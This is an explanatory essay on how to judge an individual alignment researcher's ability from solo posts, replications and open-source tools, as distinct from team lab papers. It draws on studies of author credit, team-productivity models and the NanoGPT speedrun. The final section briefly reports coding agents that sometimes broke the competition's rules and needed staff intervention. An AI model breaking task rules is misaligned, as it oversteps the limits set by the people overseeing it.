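# Using solo writing, open-source tools and independent projects to judge an alignment researcher apart from the lab team

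## Why a lab paper says little about any one of its authors

AI alignment research studies how to make AI systems act on the aims people intend, and keep doing so as the systems become more capable. Much of it happens inside the companies that build the strongest models. At Google DeepMind, the AGI Safety and Alignment Team does most of this work. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) describe the team as the company's main group working directly on technical approaches to existential risk from AI.

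Such groups publish mostly as teams. A team output is a paper, system or tool that a group produces and signs jointly. A typical lab paper has a long author list and one set of results. The experiments ran on the company's computers, often using models that outsiders cannot open up. Farquhar and Shah (2026), in *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, tell applicants that this access allows safety research that would be hard to do outside a frontier lab. Some of what a reader admires in the paper is therefore a team effect, meaning that it comes from the group's computing power, data, colleagues and management, whoever the members are.

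Author lists are also getting longer. Maganur and Kejriwal (2026) found that the average number of authors on AI preprints (papers posted before peer review) rose from 4.4 to 5.5 between 2021 and 2025. For papers with only academic authors, the average rose from 3.8 to 4.7. For papers with only industry authors, it rose from 4.6 to more than 8 in 2024 and was still above 7.7 in 2025. These figures cover AI research in general, and alignment papers may differ.

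Many of the same researchers also produce solo output, meaning posts, replications, software tools or small papers that one person made mainly outside the team's joint work. The posts often appear on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment researchers that opened in 2018. According to *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, one of the Alignment Forum's answers from 2021, only about 50 to 100 members could post there without review. Everyone else could submit a piece for vetting or publish it on the sister site LessWrong, where a member might promote it. A replication is an independent attempt to reproduce a published result, often with new code. An interpretability library is shared software for examining the internal workings of a neural network, so that new researchers don't each have to write the same tools.

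### Ability, output and reputation

Anyone judging a researcher has to distinguish ability, output and reputation. Ability is what the person can be expected to contribute to future research. Output is the work they have already produced, alone or with others. Reputation is what other people believe about them, and it depends heavily on how widely their work is noticed (votes on a post, stars on a code repository, citations). An able researcher may have almost no output after spending two years on an idea that failed, while a middling one may have a famous paper because they joined the right project. A judge who treats a team paper's citation count as a measure of one author's ability is assuming both that a widely noticed paper is good and that the team's work shows what that author can do.

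How much this matters depends on what the judge wants to predict. An employer wants to know what someone will add to a team that already has computers and colleagues. Farquhar and Shah list mission alignment, agency and teamwork among the qualities they especially want, and say they care mostly about how productive an engineer will be with strong coding agents. A funder often backs one person who has no team. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Transformative AI Fund*, for example, supports individuals as well as organisations, typically with $10,000 to $150,000. A training programme looks for people it expects to improve. A student or an official deciding whose advice to follow needs to know whose judgement is sound, which is different from knowing who can get an experiment to work.

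A funder can judge most easily from past solo output, because it closely resembles the work the grant will pay for. Solo output helps an employer only to the extent that people who work well alone also add more to a team, and that correlation may not be high.

### What the source files of 1.6 million papers show

A paper doesn't settle which author did what. Readers usually go by author order, and some journals require a statement in which the authors declare their contributions. Yang, Pei and Wu (2025), in *Writing Patterns Reveal a Hidden Division of Labor in Scientific Teams*, looked for evidence beyond both. They used macros, the shorthand commands that authors can define for themselves in LaTeX, the typesetting language of mathematics, physics and much of computer science. Someone tired of typing the code for a fraction may define `\half` and then use it for years.

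The researchers treated these habits as signatures. They collected the LaTeX source files of 1.6 million preprints from 1991 to 2023 and built a history of each author's macros. When a joint paper contained a macro from an author's earlier papers, they credited it to that author, and they split the credit if several co-authors had used it. An author's share of the writing is their number of distinct macros divided by the total for all authors. In one paper by two researchers, Huber and Lindner, the method attributes 8 macros to Huber and 40 to Lindner, so Huber gets 8/48, or one sixth, and Lindner five sixths. In slides titled *Large Teams Overshadow Individual Recognition*, Yang, Wu and Ginther compare this with the paper's own contribution statement, which lists both as having designed the research, performed it and written the paper.

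The example also shows that someone who likes defining macros will look like a heavy contributor. Lindner had 195 macros on record across all papers and used about 21% of them, while Huber had 26 and used about 31%. A first-year student with no earlier papers may barely seem to have contributed. Yang, Pei and Wu acknowledge this bias against junior authors with short publication histories.

The method is crude, but it did reasonably well in their checks. They compared its results with nearly 1,300 contribution statements from four journals. Of the people it identified as writers, 88% had declared themselves writers, and it identified 69% of everyone who had. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.50 with editing logs from Overleaf, an online LaTeX editor, but that comparison covered only two papers and 14 author records (p = 0.07). The method produced estimates for 730,914 papers. The others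 had a single author or left no usable trace.

So author order is some evidence of who wrote what. First authors wrote the most, especially in computer science, where contributions fell steeply down the list. They concentrated on technical sections such as methods and results, while last authors leaned towards introductions and discussions. A judge can reasonably guess that a lab paper's first author did much of the technical writing, but has very little evidence of what the fifth of nine authors wrote.

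In the companion study, *Large Teams Overshadow Individual Recognition*, Yang, Ginther and Wu (2025) compared the macro shares with an estimate of how other scientists assign credit. The estimate starts by giving each of a paper's n authors 1/n. An author then gains 1/m for each of their other papers that later work cites alongside this one, where m is the number of authors on that other paper. The gain counts for more when the two papers are cited together more often. In an earlier test, this procedure picked the eventual laureate in 81% of Nobel-winning papers with several authors.

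Across 181,289 joint papers, credit matched contribution less closely as teams grew. In teams of two, the first author did 0.2% more of the work than the last author and got 8% less of the credit. In teams of six, the first author did 42% more and got 13% less. Seniority predicted credit better than contribution did. Being eleven years into a career, rather than just starting, raised an author's chance of receiving the most credit by more than being the main contributor did.

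That result has two caveats. Macros only show who typed the text, so a senior author who had the idea and chose the experiment but never touched the draft would seem to have done nothing, and part of the extra credit may be deserved. The credit estimate also draws on an author's other papers, so a long career raises it almost automatically. Still, neither caveat helps someone reading a team paper, because the source files and citations can't show whether the last author supplied the idea.

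Yang, Ginther and Wu found the same pattern in 683 papers behind Nobel Prizes. The average number of authors rose from 1.5 in the early 1900s to 4.5 by 2016, while the number of laureates per paper stayed near 1.1, so the share of authors who did not receive the prize rose from 27% to 76%. This is partly because at most three people can share an award.

### Fewer papers by one person, and then more

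Someone judging a researcher could once simply read what that person had published alone, but this became hard in computer science. In *The Demise of Single-Authored Publications in Computer Science*, Ryu (2020) analyzed more than four million records and found that single-author papers fell from 40% of the total in 1990 to 7.4% in 2018. Both macro studies take their 7% figure for the 2010s from this paper, although it describes the end of the decade. Solo papers were also less visible. Those from 2018 drew 4.9% of that year's citations, less than their share of papers, even though solo papers in general were about as long as the rest and had as many references.

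The decline in single-author papers has since reversed. Alsudais (2026), in *Recent Reversal in Single-Authored Papers*, tracked a large preprint server covering physics, mathematics, computer science and five other fields. The share of papers with one author fell from 20.6% in 2015 to 10.9% in 2024, then rose to 17.0% in the third quarter of 2026. It also rose within computer science, so a changing mix of subjects does not explain the increase. Alsudais suspects that AI tools let people work without co-authors, but did not test this. If so, there will be more solo papers to read, but each will be weaker evidence of what its author can do unaided.

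### Employers and funders already use solo work

Some employers ask for solo work outright. Anthropic's careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, has a section where the company advises applicants who have done interesting independent research, written a thoughtful blog post or contributed to open source to "put that at the top of your resume". Anthropic also says there that its engineers do lots of research, its researchers do lots of engineering, and engineers are authors on all its papers, often first authors, so an outsider can't tell from job titles who did which part. Anthropic also lists a record of open-source contributions among the qualifications for its Fellows programme, a four-month research placement, though it urges people who lack some of the qualifications to apply anyway.

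MATS, a fellowship that places newcomers to AI safety with experienced mentors, accepts about 4–7% of applicants and tells them that publications, blog posts and open-source projects can all help show that they do strong research. One of its mentors, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, asks applicants to do a small piece of research as their application. According to *Neel Nanda MATS applications open, due Aug 29*, the ideal application teaches him something new. The applicant picks a hypothesis, gathers evidence for and against it, and writes it up clearly. An AI safety fund explains in *Our grantmaking process* that it gives weight to previous valuable work, especially in the area of the application, but leaves room for newcomers who show other signs of promise.

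For Google DeepMind's alignment team, by contrast, Farquhar and Shah want a short, blunt note on why the person would fit and a CV relevant to the team's needs, followed by a series of interviews. They do not ask for posts or side projects, since an employer has less need of people's blogs when it can test them directly.

All this shows that people in the field value solo work, but not that it predicts anything. The nearest data come from MATS (2026), a working analysis of the fellowship's own selection records, which compared what reviewers knew at application with the ratings mentors later gave. In MATS's breakdown by cohort, *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, the application explained 8% of the variation in ratings in one intake, 34% in the next and 26% in the one after, with 55 to 67 fellows in each. A standard coding test predicted who got in but was almost no use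 in predicting how they then did. Publication record was the most consistent predictor, but it mixes solo papers with joint ones. These percentages could be too high or too low, because small samples make a predictor look stronger than it is, while including only people good enough to be admitted makes it look weaker.

A signal, in the strict sense, is an observable fact that is more likely if a person has high ability than if they do not. The same logic applies to a person's share in a joint paper. Let H be the claim that this author was the main contributor, T the team paper with its author list, and S the solo output. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief on new evidence, gives:

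odds of H given T and S = odds of H given T × [probability of S if H is true, given T ÷ probability of S if H is false, given T]

A person's solo work, however good, should change a judge's estimate of their part in a team's paper only if work that good is more or less common among main contributors than among their co-authors. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a paper has five authors, there are no other clues, and posts as good as this author's are three times as common among main contributors as among their co-authors. The odds that this author was the main contributor then rise from 1:4 to 3:4, and the probability from 20% to about 43%. That is a large shift, but a judge who named this author as the main contributor would still be more likely wrong than right. The size of the shift depends on how much more common such posts are among main contributors, which nobody can work out from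 the paper.

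## When solo work can tell teammates apart

One team paper gives a judge a single result and several people who might deserve the credit for it. A set of papers with overlapping author lists is more useful, because the judge can compare papers that include a given person with papers that don't. In *Teams*, the economist Stéphane Bonhomme (2021) uses this idea to estimate how much individuals contribute when only their teams' output is visible, by following people who work in different teams over time. The method can include solo work as the output of a team of one.

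### One equation per paper

In the simpler of Bonhomme's two models, people's contributions add up:

output = λₙ × (sum of the members' types) + noise

A person's type is a number representing how productive they are, and it stays the same from paper to paper. The team-size factor λₙ depends only on the number of authors, n, and equals 1 for someone working alone. If λ₂ were 0.5, two equally good people would write a joint paper as good as either could write alone. A λ₂ above 0.5 means they gain from working together. The noise is anything specific to one project, such as an experiment that happened to work, and it averages zero over many projects.

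The procedure starts with a researcher, A, who has worked alone. A's solo output is a direct estimate of A's type because nobody else contributed to it. Dividing a joint paper's score by the team-size factor and subtracting A's type then gives the type of A's co-author. That estimate is used to work out the next person's type, and so on through the network. The team-size factor is estimated from people who have worked both alone and jointly. For pairs, Xu (2025), in *Team Networks with Partially Observed Links*, estimates it as the total score of the joint papers divided by the total score of the same people's solo work.

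Telling teammates apart may be impossible even with unlimited papers and no noise, which is the problem of identification. The simplest case is two people who always publish together. Each paper reflects only the sum of their types, so a hundred more joint papers would give a very precise estimate of the sum but no more information about how it divides between them.

Shuffling the teams helps tell teammates apart, but less reliably than one might expect. Suppose four researchers write only in pairs: A with B, B with C, C with D, and D with A. If A's and C's types were each 1 higher and B's and D's each 1 lower, every pair would have the same total. The four papers therefore can't separate the four researchers, even though every author list is different. If the team-size factor is known, one solo piece by any of them is enough. A solo piece by A would give A's type, the pair totals would then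 give B's and D's, and either of those would give C's.

If three researchers write in all three possible pairs, a judge who knows the factor can work out their types without solo work. Suppose the factor is 1, A and B score 9, A and C score 9, and B and C score 6. Then A's type must be 6, and B's and C's must each be 3. But if the factor is unknown, the judge could double it, halve everyone's type and get the same scores. The judge then needs some solo work to establish what a pair is worth compared with one person.

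This method suits economists because they still write alone fairly often. According to figures that Yang and colleagues cite, 26% of economics papers were solo by the 2010s, a much larger share than in computer science. Someone judging alignment researchers has fewer solo papers to use, and would like to use posts, replications and tools instead.

### Three authors and three papers

Suppose A, B and C write a paper together that scores 12, and the team-size factor is 1, so their types add up to 12. Types of 4, 4 and 4 fit this score, but so do 10, 1 and 1, and the paper gives no reason to prefer either.

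Now A publishes a solo piece that scores 6, and A and B write a paper that scores 9. A's type is 6, B's is 9 − 6 = 3, and C's is 12 − 9 = 3. If luck doesn't affect the scores, these are the only types that fit them.

Real scores contain luck. If luck had raised the score of A's solo piece to 9, the same subtraction would give B 9 − 9 = 0, and B would look useless because of a project B had no part in. C would still get 3, because C's score depends only on the two joint papers. A judge who overrates someone's blog post can therefore underrate a colleague.

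These errors build up along the chain. Suppose every paper's noise is independent and has the same variance, σ². The estimate of A then has an error variance of σ², while those of B and C each have 2σ², because each comes from subtracting one noisy score from another. If the papers were instead A alone, A with B, B with C, and C with D, the estimate of D would have an error variance of 4σ², so its typical error would be twice that of A's estimate. People whose regular co-authors also work alone are easier to judge than people several steps away from any solo work.

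The assumed team-size factor matters even more in this example than luck does. Bonhomme estimated factors of 0.67 for two economists and 0.48 for three. With those factors and the same three scores, B's type becomes 9/0.67 − 6, or about 7.4, and C's becomes 12/0.48 − 9/0.67, or about 11.6. C, who had tied with B for last place, now comes out nearly twice as productive as A. Economists have written enough solo and joint articles for these factors to be estimated, but a judge looking at one alignment team would have to guess them.

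### Putting forum posts beside lab papers

The arithmetic works only if solo and joint work are scored on the same scale. Economists can publish both in the same journals, so a measure of journal quality can score both. A forum post gets votes and a lab paper gets citations, and there is no agreed way to convert one into the other. Suppose A's solo score of 6 was for a post, and one point for a post is worth half a point for a paper. A's type is then 3 and B's is 6, which reverses their ranking.

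The model also includes no team effect beyond the team-size factor, so two pairs with the same types should do equally well on average wherever they work. That assumption fails when one person writes posts on a home computer and then writes papers with a lab's chips and unreleased models. If the lab's resources added 3 points to every joint paper, the A and B paper would have scored 6 without them, which is what A scores alone. B's true type would then be 0, and the 3 points the method credits to B would come from the lab's resources.

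C's estimate would not change, though, because it compares two papers that both had the lab's resources, and the extra 3 points cancel. Comparing lab papers with each other is therefore safer than comparing a lab paper with a post, as long as the lab adds about the same amount to each paper. A judge with several papers from one lab should look for pairs whose author lists differ by one or two names.

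More posts by A wouldn't help with either problem. Call the exchange rate c and the lab's contribution k. The joint paper then gives

score of A and B's paper = c × (A's score for posts) + B's type + k + noise

A hundred posts would measure A's score for posts very well, but c, k and B's type would remain unknown. To find c, a judge would need people who had written both posts and solo papers, and to find k, people who had worked with the same colleagues inside and outside the lab. There are probably too few of either. Asking the same experts to grade posts and papers on a single scale would deal with c, but the experts would still have to guess how much the computers helped.

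Types also have to stay constant, which is a strong assumption for people early in their careers. *Production and Learning in Teams* (Herkenhoff, Lise and colleagues) estimates a model in which workers learn from their colleagues. It finds that having more knowledgeable colleagues speeds up a person's learning only if those colleagues know more than the person does. The study is about workers in general, but it suggests that a newcomer to a strong lab may change quite quickly. Suppose A wrote the solo piece before joining and has since improved from 6 to 8. B's share of the paper that scored 9 should be 1, but a judge relying on the old piece would put it at 3. Using solo work from about the same time as the team paper avoids most of this error.

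Bonhomme's model still works if able people choose each other, but not if they choose projects whose luck they already know. Two academics who agree to write a paper before running anything come close to satisfying this condition. Bonhomme flags research and development inside firms as a harder case, and an AI lab is a firm. Suppose managers see a promising early result, worth 2 points of luck, and then move C onto the project. If C's true type is 1, the method would estimate it as 3, and someone who often joined projects at that stage would look consistently excellent.

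Failed projects tend to disappear, which introduces another form of luck. Xu extends the model to cases where a project scoring below some threshold never appears, so outsiders can't see its quality or who worked on it. The projects that do appear have been luckier than average, so their noise no longer averages zero.

If two researchers would each average 1 on solo projects and their joint projects would average 2, the true factor is 2/(1 + 1), or 1. If the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and every project below zero disappears, the surviving solo papers average about 1.29 and the surviving joint papers about 2.06. The simple ratio is then 2.06/2.58, or 0.80, which is too low because solo projects were closer to the threshold and needed more luck to survive.

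Xu found a substantial error in the same direction in economics publications, so studies that rely on published papers may understate the gains from collaboration. Xu's correction assumes that the noise is normally distributed and that projects go unpublished because they score badly, but a lab may choose not to publish a good result.

Missing failures cause two opposite errors in the estimate for B. A's surviving solo pieces make A look too good, which lowers the estimate. Missing failures also make the factor too low, which raises the estimate. For example, dividing the score of 9 by 0.8 before subtracting A's 6 would give B 5.25, when the right answer is 3. There is no general rule about which error is larger.

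The method therefore can't score each author from posts and lab papers, but it is useful for checking a judge's reasoning. Anyone who claims that B must be weak because A's posts are so good has to assume something about the exchange rate, the lab's resources and how much luck A had.

### What the economists' papers show

Economics satisfies these assumptions better than alignment research does, so it is a fair test of how well the method can work. Bonhomme found that differences between authors explained 33% of the variance in quality among solo articles, 19% among articles with two authors and 14% among articles with three.

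Even a solo article mostly reflects things other than its author's lasting productivity, because 67% is noise, which the model defines as anything specific to that article. A judge who has read one excellent post by somebody should therefore expect the next to be more ordinary. Several solo pieces are a better guide because some of the luck cancels out.

For joint articles, another part of the variance comes from sorting, the tendency of productive people to work with each other. Even if co-authors always matched perfectly, sorting could add at most another 19 percentage points for pairs, and at least 62% of the variance would still be noise. The first 19% also covers two people, so each accounts for a bit under 10% on average. With three authors, each accounts for a little under 5%. On these figures, one good paper from a team is very weak evidence about any member, even before considering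 who did what.

These percentages describe average influence across a field. They don't rule out a team in which one person did nearly everything.

The estimated factors imply that two equally able economists wrote an article about 34% better than either would have written alone (2 × 0.67 = 1.34), and that three wrote one about 44% better. These are gains in quality per article, and a joint article takes more people to write.

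Bonhomme's other, more flexible model sorts authors into a limited number of types and lets each combination of types have its own average result, so contributions no longer have to add up. This lets researchers check whether people who do well alone also do well in teams.

Solo scores don't match pair scores one to one. The lowest type and the second-lowest type had close solo scores, 0.59 and 0.80. But when each worked with the top type, which scored 14.94 alone, the lowest type's pair scored 11.27 and the second-lowest type's pair scored only 4.07.

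The additive model, with its factor of 0.67, predicts about 10.4 for the first of these pairs, which is close to the estimate, and 10.5 for the second, which is far too high. No other formula in which a better solo record makes for a better teammate would solve the problem, because it would have to score the second pair at least as high as the first, and the second pair's estimate is far lower.

Bonhomme warns that pairs of the lowest and top types are almost non-existent, so the figure of 11.27 rests on very few articles. This seriously weakens what otherwise looks like strong evidence that solo work misses something important about how people perform in teams. Those few articles may also be unusual. A leading economist who writes with an apparently undistinguished coauthor has probably seen promise in them, or already has a good idea and needs help carrying it out.

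The other pair's low score is harder to dismiss. An author with a brilliant solo record co-wrote articles that were, on average, about a quarter as good as the solo ones. Someone who read only the joint articles would badly underrate this author. An employer worried about the opposite mistake, hiring a good solo researcher who adds little to a team, would learn more from experiments in which the same people work both alone and in groups.

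### Uneven pairs

Adding types together assumes that a strong researcher can make up for a weak one point for point. Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones (2019), in *Decoding team and individual impact in science and invention*, let the data decide how far that is true. They studied 24 million research articles and 3.9 million US patents, using citations to measure impact. Each person has an index, a, which is the impact to expect when they work alone. A team's expected impact is a generalised mean of its members' indices, multiplied by a factor for team size:

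impact = βₙ × [(a₁^ρ + a₂^ρ + … + aₙ^ρ) / n]^(1/ρ)

The parameter ρ controls how much weight goes to the weaker members. At ρ = 1 the formula uses the ordinary average and so matches the additive model with β₂ equal to 2λ₂. As ρ falls, the result moves towards the lowest index in the team. At ρ = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which is the reciprocal of the average of the reciprocals. At a very high ρ, the result would depend almost entirely on the highest index in the team.

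Ahmadpoor and Jones's median estimates for papers were ρ = −1.49 and β₂ = 2.05. By these estimates, two authors with equal indices would have about twice the impact together that either would have alone, but a pair whose indices are far apart would lose much of that advantage.

For a pair of authors with indices of 2 and 8, setting ρ to −1 to keep the arithmetic easy gives a harmonic mean of 3.2. Multiplying by 2.05 gives about 6.6, which is more than three times what the weaker author would achieve alone but less than the 8 that the stronger one would. With the median ρ of −1.49, the result drops to about 6.0.

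The stronger author may have good reason to collaborate, because a joint paper may take half the time or the partner may have a skill the project needs. But a funder who compares this author's joint papers with someone else's solo papers could easily conclude that the wrong person is better.

Bonhomme, Jochmans and Weidner (2024) later estimated a milder penalty in *A Neyman-Orthogonalization Approach to the Incidental Parameter Problem in Likelihood Models*, from data on economists who published alone or in pairs between 1990 and 1999. They worked with sets of three papers, one by a pair and one by each member alone, which is the comparison a judge of solo work would want. But the median author had only four papers, so the solo averages were noisy, and putting noisy averages into a nonlinear formula distorts the result even in a very large sample.

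Their method reduces that distortion by estimating each author's productivity from some of the solo papers, keeping one back for the main calculation, and using equations that are less sensitive to errors in the productivity estimates. The correction raised the parameter corresponding to ρ from 0.13 to about 0.41, with a standard error of 0.18. The team-size factor barely changed and was about 1.28, close to the 1.34 implied by the earlier additive estimate for economists.

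The table shows each set of estimates applied to two invented pairs of authors with the same average index. The stronger author in the uneven pair would score 8 working alone.

| Estimates | Two authors at 5 | Authors at 2 and 8 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Bonhomme, additive model | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Bonhomme, Jochmans and Weidner | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| Ahmadpoor and Jones, median estimates | 10.3 | 6.0 |

Being uneven doesn't lower a pair's score in the additive model. It lowers the score by about 12% on the newer estimates for economists and about 41% on Ahmadpoor and Jones's. The rows use different measures of quality, so the percentages are safer to compare than the scores. In every row, the uneven pair does worse than its stronger member would alone.

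ρ also affects which author a joint paper is evidence about. If two authors have indices of 2 and 8 and ρ = −1, a 10% improvement in the weaker author would raise the joint result by about 8%, compared with about 2% for the same improvement in the stronger author. With the newer estimates for economists, the figures are about 4% for the weaker author and 6% for the stronger.

This matters when a judge works backwards from a joint paper. Suppose ρ = −1 and luck makes the pair's paper score 10% higher than expected. A judge who knew the stronger author's index would estimate the weaker author's at about 2.3, not far from the true 2. A judge who knew the weaker author's index would estimate the stronger author's at about 14.7, when the truth is 8. If luck had raised the score by more than 25%, no index for the stronger author, however large, would fit. So if Ahmadpoor and Jones are right about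 ρ, a judge can learn very little about a team's best member from team papers, and that person's solo work is especially valuable. On the newer figures, though, a team paper gives a firmer estimate of the stronger author than of the weaker one.

It isn't clear which applies to alignment research. The correction for noisy averages explains little of the difference, since even the uncorrected estimate for economists was above zero. The range of fields and the use of citations rather than journal quality probably matter more. Alignment papers may also depend on several skills, such as having the idea, training the model and noticing a bug that produces a false result. A low ρ seems plausible when one person's mistake can ruin everyone else's work, and a higher ρ when one good idea is enough for the paper to succeed.

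Both studies found that authors tend to work with people of similar standing. Bonhomme, Jochmans and Weidner estimated that pairing economists at random would lower the average quality of joint articles from about 7.0 to between 6.2 and 6.7. They also estimated that a strong author adds more when working with another strong author, so part of the loss comes from breaking up strong pairs.

That complicates the subtraction in the example with three authors. When A's solo piece turned out better, B looked worse. But if A is very good, A's choice to work with B is also a reason to think B is good. A judge should take both into account, and with only one joint paper, A's choice may well matter more. It is weaker evidence in a lab where a manager assigned them to the same project.

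### Why joint papers help to predict solo ones

Despite all these problems, a judge who ignores team papers and averages a person's solo work may lose useful information. Ahmadpoor and Jones tested something close to this approach. They built each person's index from all of their papers, adjusting for every co-author's index. When they left a solo paper out of the calculation, the index predicted it better than the average of the person's other solo papers did.

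A solo paper is the most direct evidence of how someone works alone, but most people have only a few, and luck plays a large part in each. Joint papers are less direct evidence, but there are many more of them.

Suppose B publishes a solo piece that scores 5. The earlier subtraction, 9 − 6, had put B at 3. If every paper is equally noisy and the team-size factor is 1, the error variance is σ² for the solo piece and 2σ² for the subtraction. The best combined estimate therefore gives the solo piece twice the weight of the subtraction, which puts B at ⅔ × 5 + ⅓ × 3, or about 4.3. Its error variance is ⅔σ², a third less than that of the solo piece alone. Each additional joint paper with a co-author whose ability is reasonably well known would reduce the variance further.

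Judging teammates by their solo work makes sense only if people who do well alone also tend to do well in teams. The success of Ahmadpoor and Jones's index suggests that this is somewhat true across science as a whole, even if it doesn't hold for every pair of types among economists. But their index measures citations, which a paper attracts partly because of its author's fame. Some of what the index predicts may be fame that carries over from joint papers to solo ones.

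A judge can use the same reasoning without calculating anything. To assess B, the judge would read B's solo work first and give it the most weight, then read B's joint papers and whatever those co-authors have done alone. The judge needs the co-authors' solo work to tell how much of a joint paper was likely to be B's, but most judges would skip it because B didn't write it.

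## Checking whose work a solo output is

The subtraction that put B at 3 works only if nobody helped A with the solo piece. If a mentor's advice accounted for 2 of A's 6 points, A's type is 4 and B's is 5.

A mentor may pick the question and leave the student to run the experiments, although picking the question is often harder. Colleagues comment on drafts, and one remark about a missing control can keep a post from being wrong. An employer may supply computing power and often, without anyone noticing, ideas, because someone who hears which experiments worked at the lab knows what to try in their own time. Strangers send bug fixes to open-source projects. AI systems write code, run experiments and draft text, and authors don't always mention it.

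Not all outside help should count against the author. What a mentor taught the author years ago is now part of the author's ability, but a mentor who designed this particular experiment may not be around for the next one. A lab's chips may not be available either if the author is leaving the lab to work on a grant. AI help is different because almost anyone can get it and the author will presumably keep using it, but it can make strong and weak researchers' output look alike.

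### The NanoGPT speedrun

A competition to train a language model quickly provides an unusually detailed public record of who helped whom. It isn't alignment research, but it uses many of the same skills. In *Modded-NanoGPT*, Keller Jordan (2024) invites anyone to train a small language model on eight Nvidia H100 chips, as fast as possible, until its loss on a fixed set of web text falls to 3.28. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. At 3.28, the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to each correct next token (a word or piece of a word) is about 3.8%. Contestants can change nearly everything except the data. Because results vary from run to run, they must submit enough logs to show, at the 1% significance level, that the average loss meets the target.

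The starting point was code by Andrej Karpathy and others, which took 45 minutes in May 2024. By 16 January 2025 the record was 2.992 minutes.

OpenAI later hired Jordan. Noam Brown, a researcher there, told the story in January 2026 as an example of how public work can lead to a job at a frontier lab. The story includes an earlier mentor, Behnam Neyshabur, then at Google, who worked with Jordan on a paper before the speedrun existed. The speedrun is still Jordan's work, but Jordan had help learning to do research. This is also a single success story, so it doesn't show how many people with good speedrun records never got such a job.

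Jordan's table of records names the contributors to each one, which shows roughly who produced the improvement. The time fell from 45 minutes to 2.992, a 15-fold speedup. Jordan is named on the first nine improvements, which brought the time down to 7.8 minutes, and on none of the next ten. The speedups from the four records that list only Jordan multiply to 1.9, those from the five Jordan shared with others to 3.0, and those from the ten by other people to 2.6. The record that broke three minutes lists six other people. It would be badly wrong to credit Jordan with the whole speedup, but these figures leave out the work of choosing the task, writing the rules and attracting the other contestants.

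Credit for a single record can be just as hard to divide. The best known of the nine introduced Muon, an optimizer (the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training). Jordan shares that record with Jeremy Bernstein. Bernstein had sent Jordan a draft paper, written with Laker Newhouse, that suggested a fast way to do the central calculation. Jordan says Muon would have been too slow to be useful with the standard method. The suggested citation for *Muon* (Jordan, Jin and colleagues, 2024) lists seven authors. One of them, Yuchen Jin, paid for most of the computing time.

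The competition carried on after Jordan's early records. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, counted 77 records by 36 contributors up to March 2026, by which time the record was 1.43 minutes. With help from an AI coding tool, a METR researcher classified each record by how non-obvious its main idea was and by where the idea came from:

| Origin of the idea | Meaning | Combined speedup |
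|---|---|---:|
| Imported | Applies a technique directly from a paper or library | 6.7× |
| Adapted | Makes significant changes to existing work | 3.0× |
| Invented | Originates in the speedrun | 1.6× |

Only one of the first 20 records, Muon, contained an invented idea, compared with a third of the later ones. Some large gains took little originality, such as record 12, which cut the time by 30%, mostly by switching to a newly released software library. These labels are one analyst's judgement, and others could draw the line between adapting and inventing differently. But they separate doing the work from having the idea, which a list of names does not. One person may have done all the work on a record using an idea from somebody else's paper.

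### Five checks, starting with the cheapest

Reading the acknowledgements takes a minute and can show that other people contributed to an apparently solo output. In May 2026 a post on a personal website, *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026), announced a new speedrun record of 81.2 seconds. Its author describes working with two classmates on a Yale course and thanks the instructors for GPUs and guidance, but a link to the post on a CV would look like solo output.

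Judges shouldn't mark authors down for every person they thank, because that will end up favouring those who thanked nobody. It is better to treat the names as a list of people to ask about the work.

The judge can also compare the date of the piece with the dates of anything its author might have relied on, such as a job at a lab, a colleague's draft, public code or a new AI model. A replication finished before the original researchers released their code is more impressive than one finished a month later. If someone's post came out well before their team started a project on the same idea, they may have brought the idea with them. Dates only show what help was available, though, and authors can alter the dates in their own copy of a code history, although the date a website received the code is harder to fake.

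A repository's version history shows who changed which lines and when. Readers can check the contributor records of interpretability libraries in the same way. But people who contribute ideas or money may not appear in these records. For example, Muon's repository shows four contributors, while its citation lists seven.

A code history also doesn't show how much work went into a change. In July, METR (2026) interviewed two prolific speedrun contributors about six of their records, and had an AI model estimate the hours from the code and the surrounding discussion. For one record, the contributor reported 40 hours of reading and experimenting, while the model estimated about 7 based on a fairly small patch. Across all six, the model's total was about 37% below the contributors' own. A short patch can easily take a week of work, though people may overstate their hours.

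Counting contributions is also misleading. The two interviewees had produced 30% of all the records but only 12% of the total speedup, partly because larger gains were available early on. The top 10 of 38 contributors accounted for 90% of the speedup.

If the piece still matters to the decision, the judge can ask the author for a page explaining why they chose the question, what else they considered, which result changed the plan, and where each main idea came from. METR's three labels are useful here, because "I adapted it from this paper, and the hard part was making it run on eight chips" is a good answer. Asking also brings out help that left no written trace. One of METR's interviewees said that casual chats with other contributors had inspired some later records.

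Asking the author what failed takes the most time and probably reveals the most. Both of METR's interviewees spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work. One estimated about 20 hours of tinkering before the first sign of success on a single record, while carrying out a good idea could take as little as ten minutes. Whoever did the work therefore remembers many dead ends that never reached the final code. A judge can ask which idea was hardest to give up, and how the author knew the problem was the idea rather than the code. Someone who contributed little can prepare an answer to the first question, but will find it harder to keep answering follow-ups.

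This is an inference from two interviews about one competition. Honest people also forget things, especially about work they did three years ago, and some are bad at talking under pressure. Letting them look through their notes beforehand takes little effort.

### AI agents in the same competition

By April 2026, four speedrun records credited an AI agent alongside a person. One of the agents, Station, found that the compiled code was silently ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months. METR points out that nobody outside the teams knows how closely the humans directed these agents or how many attempts failed first.

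Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes one such division of labour in much more detail. The company had two coding agents, Codex (running GPT-5.5) and Claude Code (running Opus 4.7), work for two weeks on another track of the speedrun. On this track the model and data are fixed, and contestants change only the optimizer and related settings to try to reach the target loss in the fewest training steps. After about 10,000 runs and 14,000 hours of chip time, Claude Code reached the target in 2,930 steps and Codex in 2,950, compared with a human record of 2,990.

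The agents were good at tuning settings and combining known methods, but neither improved on the baseline when Prime Intellect required every idea to be new. Their best results used optimizers that people had recently posted in the competition. Claude Code found one of the most important of these, Contra-Muon, only after it had stopped working and staff restarted it, which led it to look at the latest submissions. Staff intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on progress, but sometimes because an agent had broken the rules or become stuck on one method.

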